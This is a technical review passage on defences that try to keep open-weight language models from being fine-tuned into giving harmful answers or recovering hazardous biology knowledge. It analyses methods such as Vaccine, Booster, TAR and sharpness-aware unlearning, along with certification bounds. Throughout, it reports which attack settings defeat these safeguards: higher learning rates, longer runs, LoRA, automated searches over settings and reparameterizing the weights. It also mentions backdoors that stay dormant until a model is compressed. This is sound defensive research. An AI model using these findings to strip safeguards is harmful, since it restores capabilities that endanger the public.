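The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the hazardous knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on other text. The inner maximum is reached at the nearby weights where the model has regained the most hazardous knowledge, as it might if someone fine-tuned it on the forgotten material.

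Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for billions of weights. Fan and colleagues approximate it with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that other researchers developed to make models more accurate on new data. It treats the loss as linear near $\theta$:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx \ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\ell_f(\theta).$$

The worst perturbation then points along the gradient and uses up the whole radius:

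$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}.$$

Each training step computes the gradient at $\theta$, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then returns to $\theta$ and applies the second gradient, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

Putting $\delta^*$ into the linear approximation gives $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$, so the training lowers both the forget loss and its slope. The second term has the same form as the safety margin that an ellipsoid adds to a linear constraint. That margin is exact for a linear constraint, but a model's loss is not linear. Where the gradient is zero, the formula adds no margin, even if the loss rises sharply a short distance away. So the training doesn't guarantee anything, even inside the ball.

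### What each defence perturbs

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) perturb activations instead of weights. They first fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-2-7B on datasets with increasing shares of harmful examples, and measured its activations on the prompts from its safety training. The more harmful data they used, the further these activations drifted from their original values. To make the model insensitive to this drift, Vaccine shifts the outputs of all the attention layers, which combine information from different words, during safety training. The shifts have a combined distance $\rho$ and go in the direction that most raises the loss, so the model has to learn to refuse despite them.

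*Targeted Vaccine* (T-Vaccine, 2024) saves memory by perturbing only selected layers. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it samples these layers in proportion to the size of their gradients on harmful data. They also describe vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), which runs a trial attack and groups the safety examples by whether the model forgets them. It then trains under weight perturbations, giving more importance to whichever group the model performs worse on. This is distributionally robust optimization over two groups of examples rather than a whole neighbourhood of distributions.

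Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine Vaccine with Booster, which simulates a harmful training step. The combined method, VaccineBooster, moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the harmful loss and compares the harmful gradient before and after the move. It then adds the difference to a safety gradient computed under Vaccine's shifted activations. After an attack, VaccineBooster produced the least harmful content, while a version without the activation shift refused most often, in five cases out of ten. With ten prompts and one run per setting, the difference could easily be chance, and Akram and colleagues call it only an observed pattern.

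| Defence | What it perturbs | Harmful material it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Outputs of all attention layers | Only the requests that the model learns to refuse |
| T-Vaccine | Activations of selected layers | Harmful examples, to select the layers |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Weights | The hazardous text to forget |
| VAA | Weights | Harmful examples, for the trial attack |
| VaccineBooster | Attention outputs and weights | Harmful examples, for the simulated step |

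The radii of these methods are not comparable. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10, but these measure shifts in activations rather than weights. Even the two methods that shift attention outputs use $\rho$ differently. Vaccine spreads a total shift of length $\rho$ over all the layers, while VaccineBooster shifts each layer by $\rho$. In a 32-layer model, the same $\rho$ therefore gives VaccineBooster a combined shift almost six times as long.

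### The case for a ball

A limit on distance is tractable because approximating the worst case takes one extra gradient computation per step. Vaccine takes about twice as long as ordinary safety training and uses hardly any more memory, and the developer runs it only once.

The definition of a ball also doesn't depend on the attacker's data, optimizer or learning rate. A safeguard that held throughout the ball would hold against every training run that ended inside it, and against changes that involve no training, such as rounding the weights to save memory. Every defence in the table except Vaccine gives up some of this generality by using examples of what an attacker might train on, either to compute the loss that determines the worst direction or to choose what to perturb.

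Training against the worst direction also works better than training against random noise, as one would expect against an adversary. Fan and colleagues tested both on hazardous biology questions with four options, where guessing gives 75 per cent wrong answers. After an attacker made three training passes over 20 hazardous texts, the model with worst-case training still got 59 per cent wrong, compared with 42 per cent for the model trained with random noise and 37 per cent for a model with plain unlearning. Huang and colleagues found a similar difference for activations. At one pair of settings, the worst-case version gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often than the random one and was almost 20 points more accurate on the user's own task.

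The third attraction is proof. Mathematicians can sometimes show that no change inside a ball alters a network's answer.

### What the proofs cover

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, study classifiers, which give each possible answer a score and choose the highest. The margin is the gap between two scores, for example those of the chosen answer and the runner-up. Tsai and colleagues let every weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network change by up to $\epsilon$, and prove that the margin between answers $i$ and $j$ changes by no more than

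$$\epsilon\;\|W^L_i-W^L_j\|_1\;\|z^{N-1}\|_1\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} r_k .$$

Here $z^{N-1}$ is the input to the perturbed layer, $W^L_i$ is the row of final-layer weights that produces score $i$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The number $r_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of layer $k$. If the change is in the final layer, the bound is $2\epsilon\|z^{L-1}\|_1$.

Suppose the final layer has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and the margin is 10. The bound on the change in the margin is then $8{,}192\,\epsilon$, so the answer can't flip if no final-layer weight changes by more than about 0.0012. With slightly larger changes, an adversary can flip it by adjusting every weight behind the two scores to lower one and raise the other. Random changes of the same size would typically move the margin by only about 0.1.

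The product makes the bound much looser for earlier layers. With ten layers in between and an $r_k$ of 10 for each, it multiplies the bound by ten billion. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation functions are non-negative, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Tsai and colleagues extend the results to convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, but a language model's attention layers do not meet these assumptions.

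In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) study the smallest weight change that produces a chosen new output. For one layer and one input, the exact size of this change is the distance the layer's output has to move divided by the length of the layer's input. This formula requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that one can work backwards from the new output to what the layer must produce. They checked it on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They also show that a change meant to alter the outputs for only a few inputs has low rank, so LoRA's thin matrices could express it.

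Their more general bound applies to any architecture and to changes in all layers at once. An answer with margin $\gamma$ can flip only if

$$\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L_\theta},$$

where $L_\theta$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the weights do. In the final-layer example $L_\theta$ is 64, so no change to that layer smaller than 0.11 in Euclidean distance can flip the answer. For a whole network the constant is hard to find, and Evans and Tanner estimate it. A certificate needs a true upper limit, because an estimate that is too low makes the guarantee false.

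Evans and Tanner apply their results to backdoors, hidden behaviours, that stay dormant until a user compresses the model, and derive thresholds for how much compression is safe. A norm ball suits this problem because the compression method limits how far the weights move. Safeguards are harder to certify because fine-tuning has no such built-in limit, and because a safeguard has to hold for every harmful request, while each of these bounds concerns the answer to one input. The request with the smallest margin relative to its sensitivity therefore sets the radius.

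### How far does fine-tuning move a model?

Most people who fine-tune language models use Adam or a close relative. This optimizer divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. As a result, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. In 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by about 0.01. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Euclidean distance is then at most about

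$$0.01\times\sqrt{8\times10^{9}}\approx 894.$$

Reaching this figure would require every weight to keep moving in the same direction at every step. If each step's direction were random, each weight would typically move $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx 32$ times the learning rate rather than 1,000 times, and the total would be about 28.

| Change to the weights | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Radius that Fan and colleagues chose for models with 7 billion weights | 0.01 |
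| Smallest final-layer change that flips the answer in the example above | 0.11 |
| One full Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, if a typical weight is 0.02 | about 3 |
| 1,000 Adam steps in random directions | 28 |
| 1,000 Adam steps in a constant direction | 894 |

A single full step is about ninety times as long as the radius used in training. Attackers can also go much further than the last row. The longest attacks by Zloczower and colleagues ran for 3,375 steps, with learning rates that rose to a peak of between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and then fell. Applied to all 8 billion weights, that schedule would allow a distance of between 1,500 and 15,000. (They used LoRA, where the learning rate moves the entries of the thin matrices and the distance depends on the product, so the figures do not describe their runs.)

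Real runs move the weights much less than the upper limit allows. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports how far various unlearning methods moved the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The distances range from the order of 10 to the order of 100. The unlearning runs lasted about 39,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which would allow a distance of up to 1,300 if they used Adam, as the original training did. The methods that moved the weights least therefore covered around 1 per cent of the possible distance. An image classifier is a poor guide to a language model, but even 1 per cent of 894 is about 9, or 900 times the radius of 0.01.

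Training with a larger radius can make the model more robust, but the model may also lose knowledge it is supposed to keep. Fan and colleagues tried this on a model that was meant to forget the Harry Potter books. A radius of 0.001 helped little. A radius of 0.1 is still shorter than one ordinary training step, but it lowered the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep from 35 to 24. That score had been 67 before any unlearning. Before the attack, the model had still forgotten everything they tested, although Fan and colleagues say that such large perturbations prevent effective forgetting.

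Sharpness-aware unlearning slowed relearning in these experiments despite the small radius. At any learning rate above about 0.0000001, the first full Adam step on all 7 billion weights would move the model out of the ball, so the benefit must come from a flat region that happens to extend well beyond it.

### A ball that covers the attack covers too much

Even if a developer could train against a radius of 900, the ball would contain many models that have little to do with fine-tuning attacks, and some that make the guarantee impossible.

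The model from before the safeguard was added is often close to the released one. Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology in 125 steps at learning rates of up to 0.00001. With an optimizer like Adam, those steps could have moved the 7 billion weights a Euclidean distance of at most about 105. The original model, with its hazardous knowledge and ability intact, therefore lies within 105 of the released one, so a guarantee that every model within a larger radius is safe would be false. For any safeguard that a developer adds by fine-tuning, the guaranteed radius has to be shorter than the distance the safeguard training moved the weights, but an attacker can move them further.

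Data filtering avoids this problem because the developer never trains a hazardous version. If the developer then trained the filtered model on the removed documents for 1,000 steps, the result would lie within a distance of about 900 from the release and might well have much of the missing knowledge. An attacker without those documents or a substitute has no gradient that leads to that model, and a blind search through 8 billion weights would be hopeless. A guarantee for the whole ball would still be false, because the ball contains that model even though such an attacker could not find it.

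The ball also contains broken models. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02, the full weight vector has a length of about 1,800, and setting a random quarter of the weights to zero moves it by about 900. A broken model is useless to an attacker, but a defence can still end up guarding against it. Vaccine, for instance, looks for the shift that most raises the loss on safe answers, and a model that produces gibberish also has a high loss on them.

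### Does distance predict resistance to relearning?

Siddiqui and colleagues use distance to ask whether an unlearned model resists relearning better when its weights are further from the original model's, not to limit how far an attacker can move the weights.

The researchers chose image classifiers because the correct result of unlearning is then known. It is a model trained from scratch without the images to be forgotten. In one experiment the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The model trained from scratch recognized slightly under half of them, and further training on the other images did not change that. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level. But when the researchers fine-tuned those models only on the remaining images, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent.

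The vulnerable methods had barely moved the weights, and the more resistant ones had moved them further. Siddiqui and colleagues then tested whether distance helps by deliberately moving the weights further from the original model. One of their methods adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, which alone moves ResNet-18 by about 67, and then retrains on the images to be kept. Another directly rewards distance from the original. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, which puts a barrier of high loss between the old and new models without moving the weights as far, resisted relearning less well than these two. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than such a barrier did.

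This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers increased the distance themselves and resistance rose. It is less clear that distance caused the rise. Adding noise and then retraining destroys information throughout the network and comes closer to training from scratch, so the destruction may have increased both distance and resistance. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour, so a developer could increase the distance without changing what the model does. The most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, which would be a serious drawback for a language model. The pattern held for a second, larger classifier and other image collections, but the researchers tested no language models.

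Something similar may happen in large language models. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work in which just rounding an unlearned language model's weights more coarsely brought the knowledge back. They suggest that unlearning changes the weights of such large models so little that rounding can return them to their old values. Their own image classifiers did not have this weakness.

### Other ways to measure distance

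A defender of norm balls could reply that plain Euclidean distance is the wrong measure. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a radius proportional to the norm of the network's weights, $\|\delta\|_2\le\gamma\|\theta\|_2$. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) uses the same kind of limit for unlearning in image classifiers, with $\gamma=0.01$ by default. For 8 billion weights of typical size 0.02, that gives a radius of about 18, or 1,800 times the absolute radius of 0.01. A real fine-tuning run might move the weights that far, so a relative radius is at least a more sensible starting point.

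A larger ball still treats all directions alike, and it has other drawbacks. Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand both altered images and altered weights, and varied the size of the weight changes. Training with small weight changes improved resistance to altered images somewhat, but training with larger ones reduced it substantially. They suggest that the network had to divide its limited capacity between the two tasks.

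The limit could instead apply to how much the model's outputs change. For harmful requests this is circular, because a successful attack changes those outputs a great deal, so a small enough limit excludes every successful attack by definition. A limit on changes to ordinary answers makes more sense, because an attacker who wants a capable model has a reason to keep those answers about as good as before. But it doesn't restrict how the answers to harmful requests change, so there may be no release that withstands every attack it allows. No simple formula describes which weights satisfy it, so it also loses the main advantage of a limit on how far the weights move.

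Tsai and colleagues' theorem limits the change in each weight separately, which is the measure of distance that best fits Adam. After $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, every weight is within about $\eta T$ of where it started, so a box of that size contains the whole run, whatever the data. But to justify the size of the box, the developer has to say which learning rates and how many steps an attacker might use. The attacker can raise the learning rate without using more computing time, though too high a rate ruins the model, while every extra step takes more computing time.

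## Is a limit on training steps the right limit?

A step budget allows the attacker at most $T$ training updates. Unlike a large norm ball, it excludes models that the attacker could not reach by training. Attackers' limited computing time also restricts how many updates they can make. Several research groups have therefore trained models against short simulated attacks, hoping that the protection would carry over to longer real ones.

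### How a look-ahead defence works

During defensive training, the developer repeats four operations:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for $K$ steps, as an attacker would. Call the result $\theta_K$.
2. Compute a penalty $R(\theta_K)$, which is high if the simulated attack worked.
3. Work out which small change to $\theta$ would have made the penalty lower.
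4. Make that change to $\theta$, along with one that preserves ordinary abilities, and throw the copy away.

The third operation is the difficult one. Suppose each simulated step is plain gradient descent on the harmful loss $h$ with learning rate $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta_K) = \big(I-\alpha\nabla^2 h(\theta_0)\big)\cdots\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2 h(\theta_{K-1})\big)\,\nabla R(\theta_K),$$

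where $\theta_0=\theta$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2 h$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. Software can multiply by these matrices without storing them, but over many steps this takes a great deal of memory. The first-order approximation drops them. The developer computes the gradient of the penalty at the attacked weights $\theta_K$ and applies it to the original weights $\theta$.

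A model with a single weight $a$ shows the effect of the missing matrices. If the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.01, each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to $a=1$. After 64 steps 53 per cent of the distance remains, and after 500 steps 0.7 per cent. Moving the released weight by 1 therefore changes the final weight by 0.53 after a 64-step attack, but by only 0.007 after a 500-step attack. The first-order approximation gives 1 in both cases. To keep the loss above 0.01 for 500 steps, the developer would have to release a weight about 22 away from the attacker's target, and for 1,000 steps about 3,300 away.

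A language model's loss is not a parabola, and a plateau could delay an attacker for much longer, as defence designers hope. But the developer controls only the starting point, and on a parabola the starting point's influence shrinks with every step.

### Blocking one task in a very small model

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach with a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They wanted a model that could name a person's profession but would be hard to train to identify the person's gender. They used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and biographies in which they had replaced the pronouns with "they" or "their". The simulated attacker learned its own output layer and learning rate, which made it stronger.

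For the real attack, the researchers searched over 50 training set-ups, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. After defensive training with 16 simulated steps, the attacked model identified gender about as badly as a model trained from random weights, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. Without the simulated steps, the defence had no visible effect. So the defence can withstand an attack about 60 times as long as the simulated one, at least for a tiny model and a single two-way classification.

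Henderson and colleagues did not define success as surviving a number of steps. They compared the attacker's cost with the cost of starting from scratch:

$$\text{saving} = C(\text{random weights}, p) - C(\text{released weights}, p),$$

where $C$ is the cost of reaching performance $p$ on the harmful task. If the saving is zero, the attacker gains nothing from having the released model. They suggest several units for $C$, including arithmetic operations, training steps, the number of settings searched and elapsed time. Their experiment measured something else, namely how much better the released model did than a random one with the same few examples, and they left computing costs to later work. For gender classification, starting from scratch is cheap. For the abilities of a large language model it is enormously expensive, so a defence that met this standard would be very strong.

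### Sixty-four simulated steps

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applies the idea to Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Its method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. The developer then runs 750 rounds of look-ahead training against 64-step attacks from six set-ups, using the first-order approximation. To save computing time, TAR evaluates the penalty at many points along each simulated attack, so one run represents attacks of many lengths.

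The choice of penalty turned out to matter a great deal. MLAC rewards a high harmful loss after the simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words):

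$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy over Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is highest, at about 11.8, when every token is equally likely. Training for high entropy kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. In one real attack, the loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps.

The researchers then ran 26 attacks on the model with the biology safeguard and tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a set of four-option questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the undefended model scored 70.5 per cent. After the attacks, TAR averaged 35.2 per cent, while four other methods averaged between 61 and 66 per cent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

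The attacks varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of trained weights, but all 26 ran for 500 steps. An average over attacks is also the wrong summary for a claim of robustness, which depends on the most damaging attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up unevenly against attacks that trained only a few added weights and against some learning rates. TAR's training objective also averages over the simulated attacks, whereas the developer's min-max problem requires the maximum.

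An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined hazardous and harmless training, and the model scored 58.7 per cent after such attacks. When the researchers added a 64-step version of this combination to the simulated attacks, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. However, a developer can only make this improvement before releasing the model.

The claimed length of protection has also dropped, from thousands of fine-tuning steps in the paper's August 2024 abstract to hundreds in the current one. After the first release, outside researchers found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to data-loading software that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used only orders that also occurred in the defensive training. After they corrected the fault, the attacker's loss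 stayed on its plateau for 500 steps in every order they tried, and varied widely after that.

They also found that the plateau grew higher and longer as they raised $K$ from 8 to 64. A developer can therefore use more compute to protect against more fine-tuning steps, although no formula gives the number of real steps that 64 simulated ones will protect against.

### One simulated step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step and penalize the resulting fall in harmful loss:

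$$\min_{w}\; f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right].$$

Here $w$ is the weights and $f$ is the loss on refusals. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the simulated step a fixed length $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so Booster penalizes the slope of the harmful loss $h$. Sharpness-aware unlearning with radius $\rho$ adds almost the same term, $\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$. A step budget and a norm ball are therefore nearly the same limit when the simulated attack is a single step of fixed length.

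The first-order approximation does little harm in this case. It ignores how the direction of the simulated step changes with $w$, but that step already points in the direction of steepest descent, so a small change in direction barely affects how much the loss falls. Each update needs three gradients, and safety training took about 1.9 hours instead of 0.5.

Lengthening the simulated step doesn't extend the protection. After the researchers' standard attack, the model gave harmful answers to 31.8 per cent of test requests with no look-ahead, 8.3 per cent with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, and 72.4 per cent with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The researchers suggest that a step as large as 0.5 no longer resembles the harmful training it is meant to simulate.

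Booster is meant for hosted fine-tuning services. Its tests used uploads in which 10 per cent of the examples were harmful, and each job made 20 passes through the data in batches of ten.

| Examples uploaded | Training steps | Harmful answers with Booster | Harmful answers without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.3% | 33.7% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 20.1% | 63.9% |
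| 2,000 | 4,000 | 33.6% | 74.0% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 50.9% | 75.3% |

An upload of 2,000 examples did as much damage with Booster as 1,000 did without it. A provider could use that difference because it runs the training and can reject uploads of more than 500 examples or stop every job at 1,000 steps. The step budget is then a rule that customers have to follow, provided they can't send the finished model back for another round. With open weights, the budget is only a guess about what the attacker will do.

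### What does a step measure?

The amount of training in one step depends on the batch size and other settings. The attacks on TAR used batches of 32, 64 or 128 examples, so 500 steps used between 16,000 and 64,000 examples. The 3,375-step attacks by Zloczower and colleagues used batches of eight, or 27,000 examples in total. A typical 500-step attack on TAR used more, at 32,000.

The content of the examples matters too. Huang and colleagues fixed the upload at 1,000 examples, and therefore 2,000 steps, and varied the share of harmful ones. With Booster in place, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.8 per cent of requests when 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, and to 25.5 per cent when 20 per cent of the examples were harmful.

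The length of a training step depends on both the learning rate and the optimizer. One full step of AdamW, a common version of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.00002 moves a model of 8 billion weights by a Euclidean distance of about 1.8. Plain gradient descent multiplies the learning rate by the gradient. If the gradient has a length of 10, 500 steps at the same learning rate move the weights by at most 0.1. Two of the 26 attacks on TAR used gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, at the learning rates chosen for AdamW. Momentum might make the steps ten times longer, but all 500 together would still move the weights less than one full AdamW step, so under these assumptions those two attacks tested very little.

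The number of trained weights also matters. LoRA typically trains well under 1 per cent as many weights as full fine-tuning, usually at a higher learning rate. In one test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 20 billion weights, without the defence they were studying. The model took 580 steps to reach a task score of 60 per cent at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 193 steps at 0.001. Someone who tested only the lower rate could report that this model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning.

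Other units avoid some of these problems. Counting examples removes the dependence on batch size, but an example may be a sentence or a page long. Counting tokens corrects for that, and Zloczower and colleagues plot their results against the number of answer tokens the attacker has trained on. They warn that different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and that the count does not measure the amount of computation. The count leaves out tokens in the requests, which the model also processes, and a larger model needs more computation per token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

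The number of arithmetic operations is the closest measure of what the attacker pays for computing, but it doesn't show how hard the data was to get. Three passes through 9,000 examples take about as much computing as one pass through 27,000 different examples of the same length, but the larger set would be harder to collect and would probably teach the model more. A budget should therefore limit both computing and the number of distinct harmful examples.

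These attacks are also small when measured in tokens. Zloczower and colleagues cut each example off at 512 tokens, so their longest attack processed at most 14 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, roughly a million times as many. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model. That exclusion is reasonable, but an attacker could stay well below the threshold and still train on far more tokens than any attack tested so far.

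### One defence at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues show how much a step count can depend on the learning rate. They fine-tuned a series of models to recover hazardous biology knowledge and counted the steps until each scored above 60 per cent on the WMDP questions, stopping after 510. They repeated this at several learning rates, with three random seeds each. The models included ones treated with TAR, sharpness-aware unlearning and ELM (another unlearning method), and one protected by data filtering.

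| Model | Score before the attack | Steps at 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 28% | not reached | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering (different base model) | 41% | – | – | – | not reached | 126 |

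At the lowest rate, TAR scored 31 per cent after 510 steps, which looks like a success. At ten times that rate, it passed 60 per cent after about 66 steps. Most of these rates lie within the range that Tamirisa and colleagues tested for 500 steps, so the two groups' results conflict. The groups used different versions of Llama and may have used different data or batch sizes, any of which could affect the step count.

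The learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far AdamW can move each weight. If the learning rate stayed constant during each run, this product was 0.00063, 0.00061 and 0.00066 for TAR at the three middle rates, so the safeguard may fail once the weights have moved a certain distance. At the lowest rate, 510 steps give a product of only 0.00051, so that run may have been too short. The evidence is only suggestive, because the product was three times as large at the highest rate, and the score had barely risen when the lowest-rate run ended. The lowest rate is also close to the rate below which many language models stop learning, according to Rosati and colleagues.

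Even the undefended model needed between 10 and 93 steps. Where TAR reached the target, it took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model at the same learning rate. At the lowest rate, it took more than five times as many. This multiple describes the defence better than TAR's raw step count because it varies less. The raw count ranges from 66 to more than 510. TAR's lower starting score probably explains little of the delay, because ELM started lower still and needed only 23 steps at a rate of 0.00001, compared with 20 for the undefended model.

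### Continuing the attack

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who study attacks that alter a model's inputs, have long advised testers to double the length of an attack and check that it doesn't become more successful. They could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues applied this advice to fine-tuning. They installed six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and attacked every combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful requests and answers.

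They tested the models at 21 points along each run and plotted harmfulness and capability against the amount of training. To measure harmfulness, an automated judge scored the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability was the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to final harmfulness, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and 0.528 for the undefended model under the same attack.

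Other runs at the highest rate turned out quite differently from one another:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

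The attack on Vaccine succeeded by any standard, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP, a self-destructing defence, reduced the model's capability by 13 per cent, so the attack would narrowly fail under a 10 per cent limit on capability loss like the one in TamperBench. VAA on Qwen3 left the attacker with a model that did little better than guessing.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, as harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's capability by more than a third, from 0.664, before any attack began. The model may give few harmful answers partly because it is less able to answer any question well.

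Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same dataset and training objective. Other seeds could change individual results, as TAR's trouble with the order of examples showed, but they would be unlikely to reverse a pattern that held in all 72 runs. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. They varied how long the attacker trained, but not how many distinct examples the attacker had. They used the same capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, which could make those defences look better than they are. They tested neither TAR nor MLAC, so the only look-ahead defences in the experiment are Booster and CTRAP, which simulate one step each. A defence trained on longer simulated attacks might last longer.

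An attacker who planned a short run from the beginning could also have done more damage in the first 337 steps than the curves show, because the learning rate rose gradually over those steps.

### What is a delay worth?

Most of these researchers would not be surprised that their defences eventually fail. Tamirisa and colleagues say that an attacker can eventually get around TAR, but that it increases the resources an attacker initially needs. They also point out that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and that making misuse harder helps them meet it. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue for increasing the computing, data and skill that misuse requires, alongside licences and other restrictions.

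The case for a limit on training steps is strongest when users are not trying to break the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidental misuse, where slowing down harmful training is useful in itself, from defending against motivated attackers. A step limit suits ordinary customers because they stop training when the model does their task well, which has nothing to do with the safeguard. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1.

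A motivated attacker will keep training, so the value of a delay depends on its length. Defenses have so far produced only short delays. Booster doubled the number of examples needed to cause the same harm in one comparison, and TAR multiplied the number of steps by three to seven. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Making an attack five times longer would matter if the undefended attack took a year, but even thousands of updates may take only minutes.

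A defence can also slow attackers down by making them search for settings that work. Someone who attacked TAR only at the lowest learning rate might give up after 510 steps. But trying all five rates would have taken about 840 steps in total, compared with about 170 for the undefended model. Software can run such a search unattended, and only one person has to complete it, because anyone can then download the altered model without doing any training.

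## Do these limits survive a rewriting of the weights?

An attacker who holds the weights can change them without any training. Many different lists of weights give a model exactly the same outputs, so the attacker can replace the released list with an equivalent one, called a reparameterization, and start fine-tuning from there. The model still refuses whatever it refused before, but the rewriting can change both the distance to a harmful model and the number of updates needed to reach it.

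### One function, two starting points

In a toy model with two weights, $f(x)=abx$, the developer releases the model with $b=0$, so it outputs zero for every input. The attacker wants $ab=1$ and trains on the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. No test of the outputs could distinguish the release $(a,b)=(10,0)$ from $(0.1,0)$.

At $(a,0)$ the gradient is $(0,-a)$, so one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ leaves $a$ unchanged and raises $b$ from zero to $\eta a$. The product $ab$ is then $\eta a^2$.

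| | Released at (10, 0) | Released at (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest weights with $ab=1$ | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| Product $ab$ after one step at a learning rate of 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Steps until the loss is at most 0.01, at that rate | 1 | about 390 |
| Learning rate that reaches $ab=1$ in one step | 0.01 | 100 |

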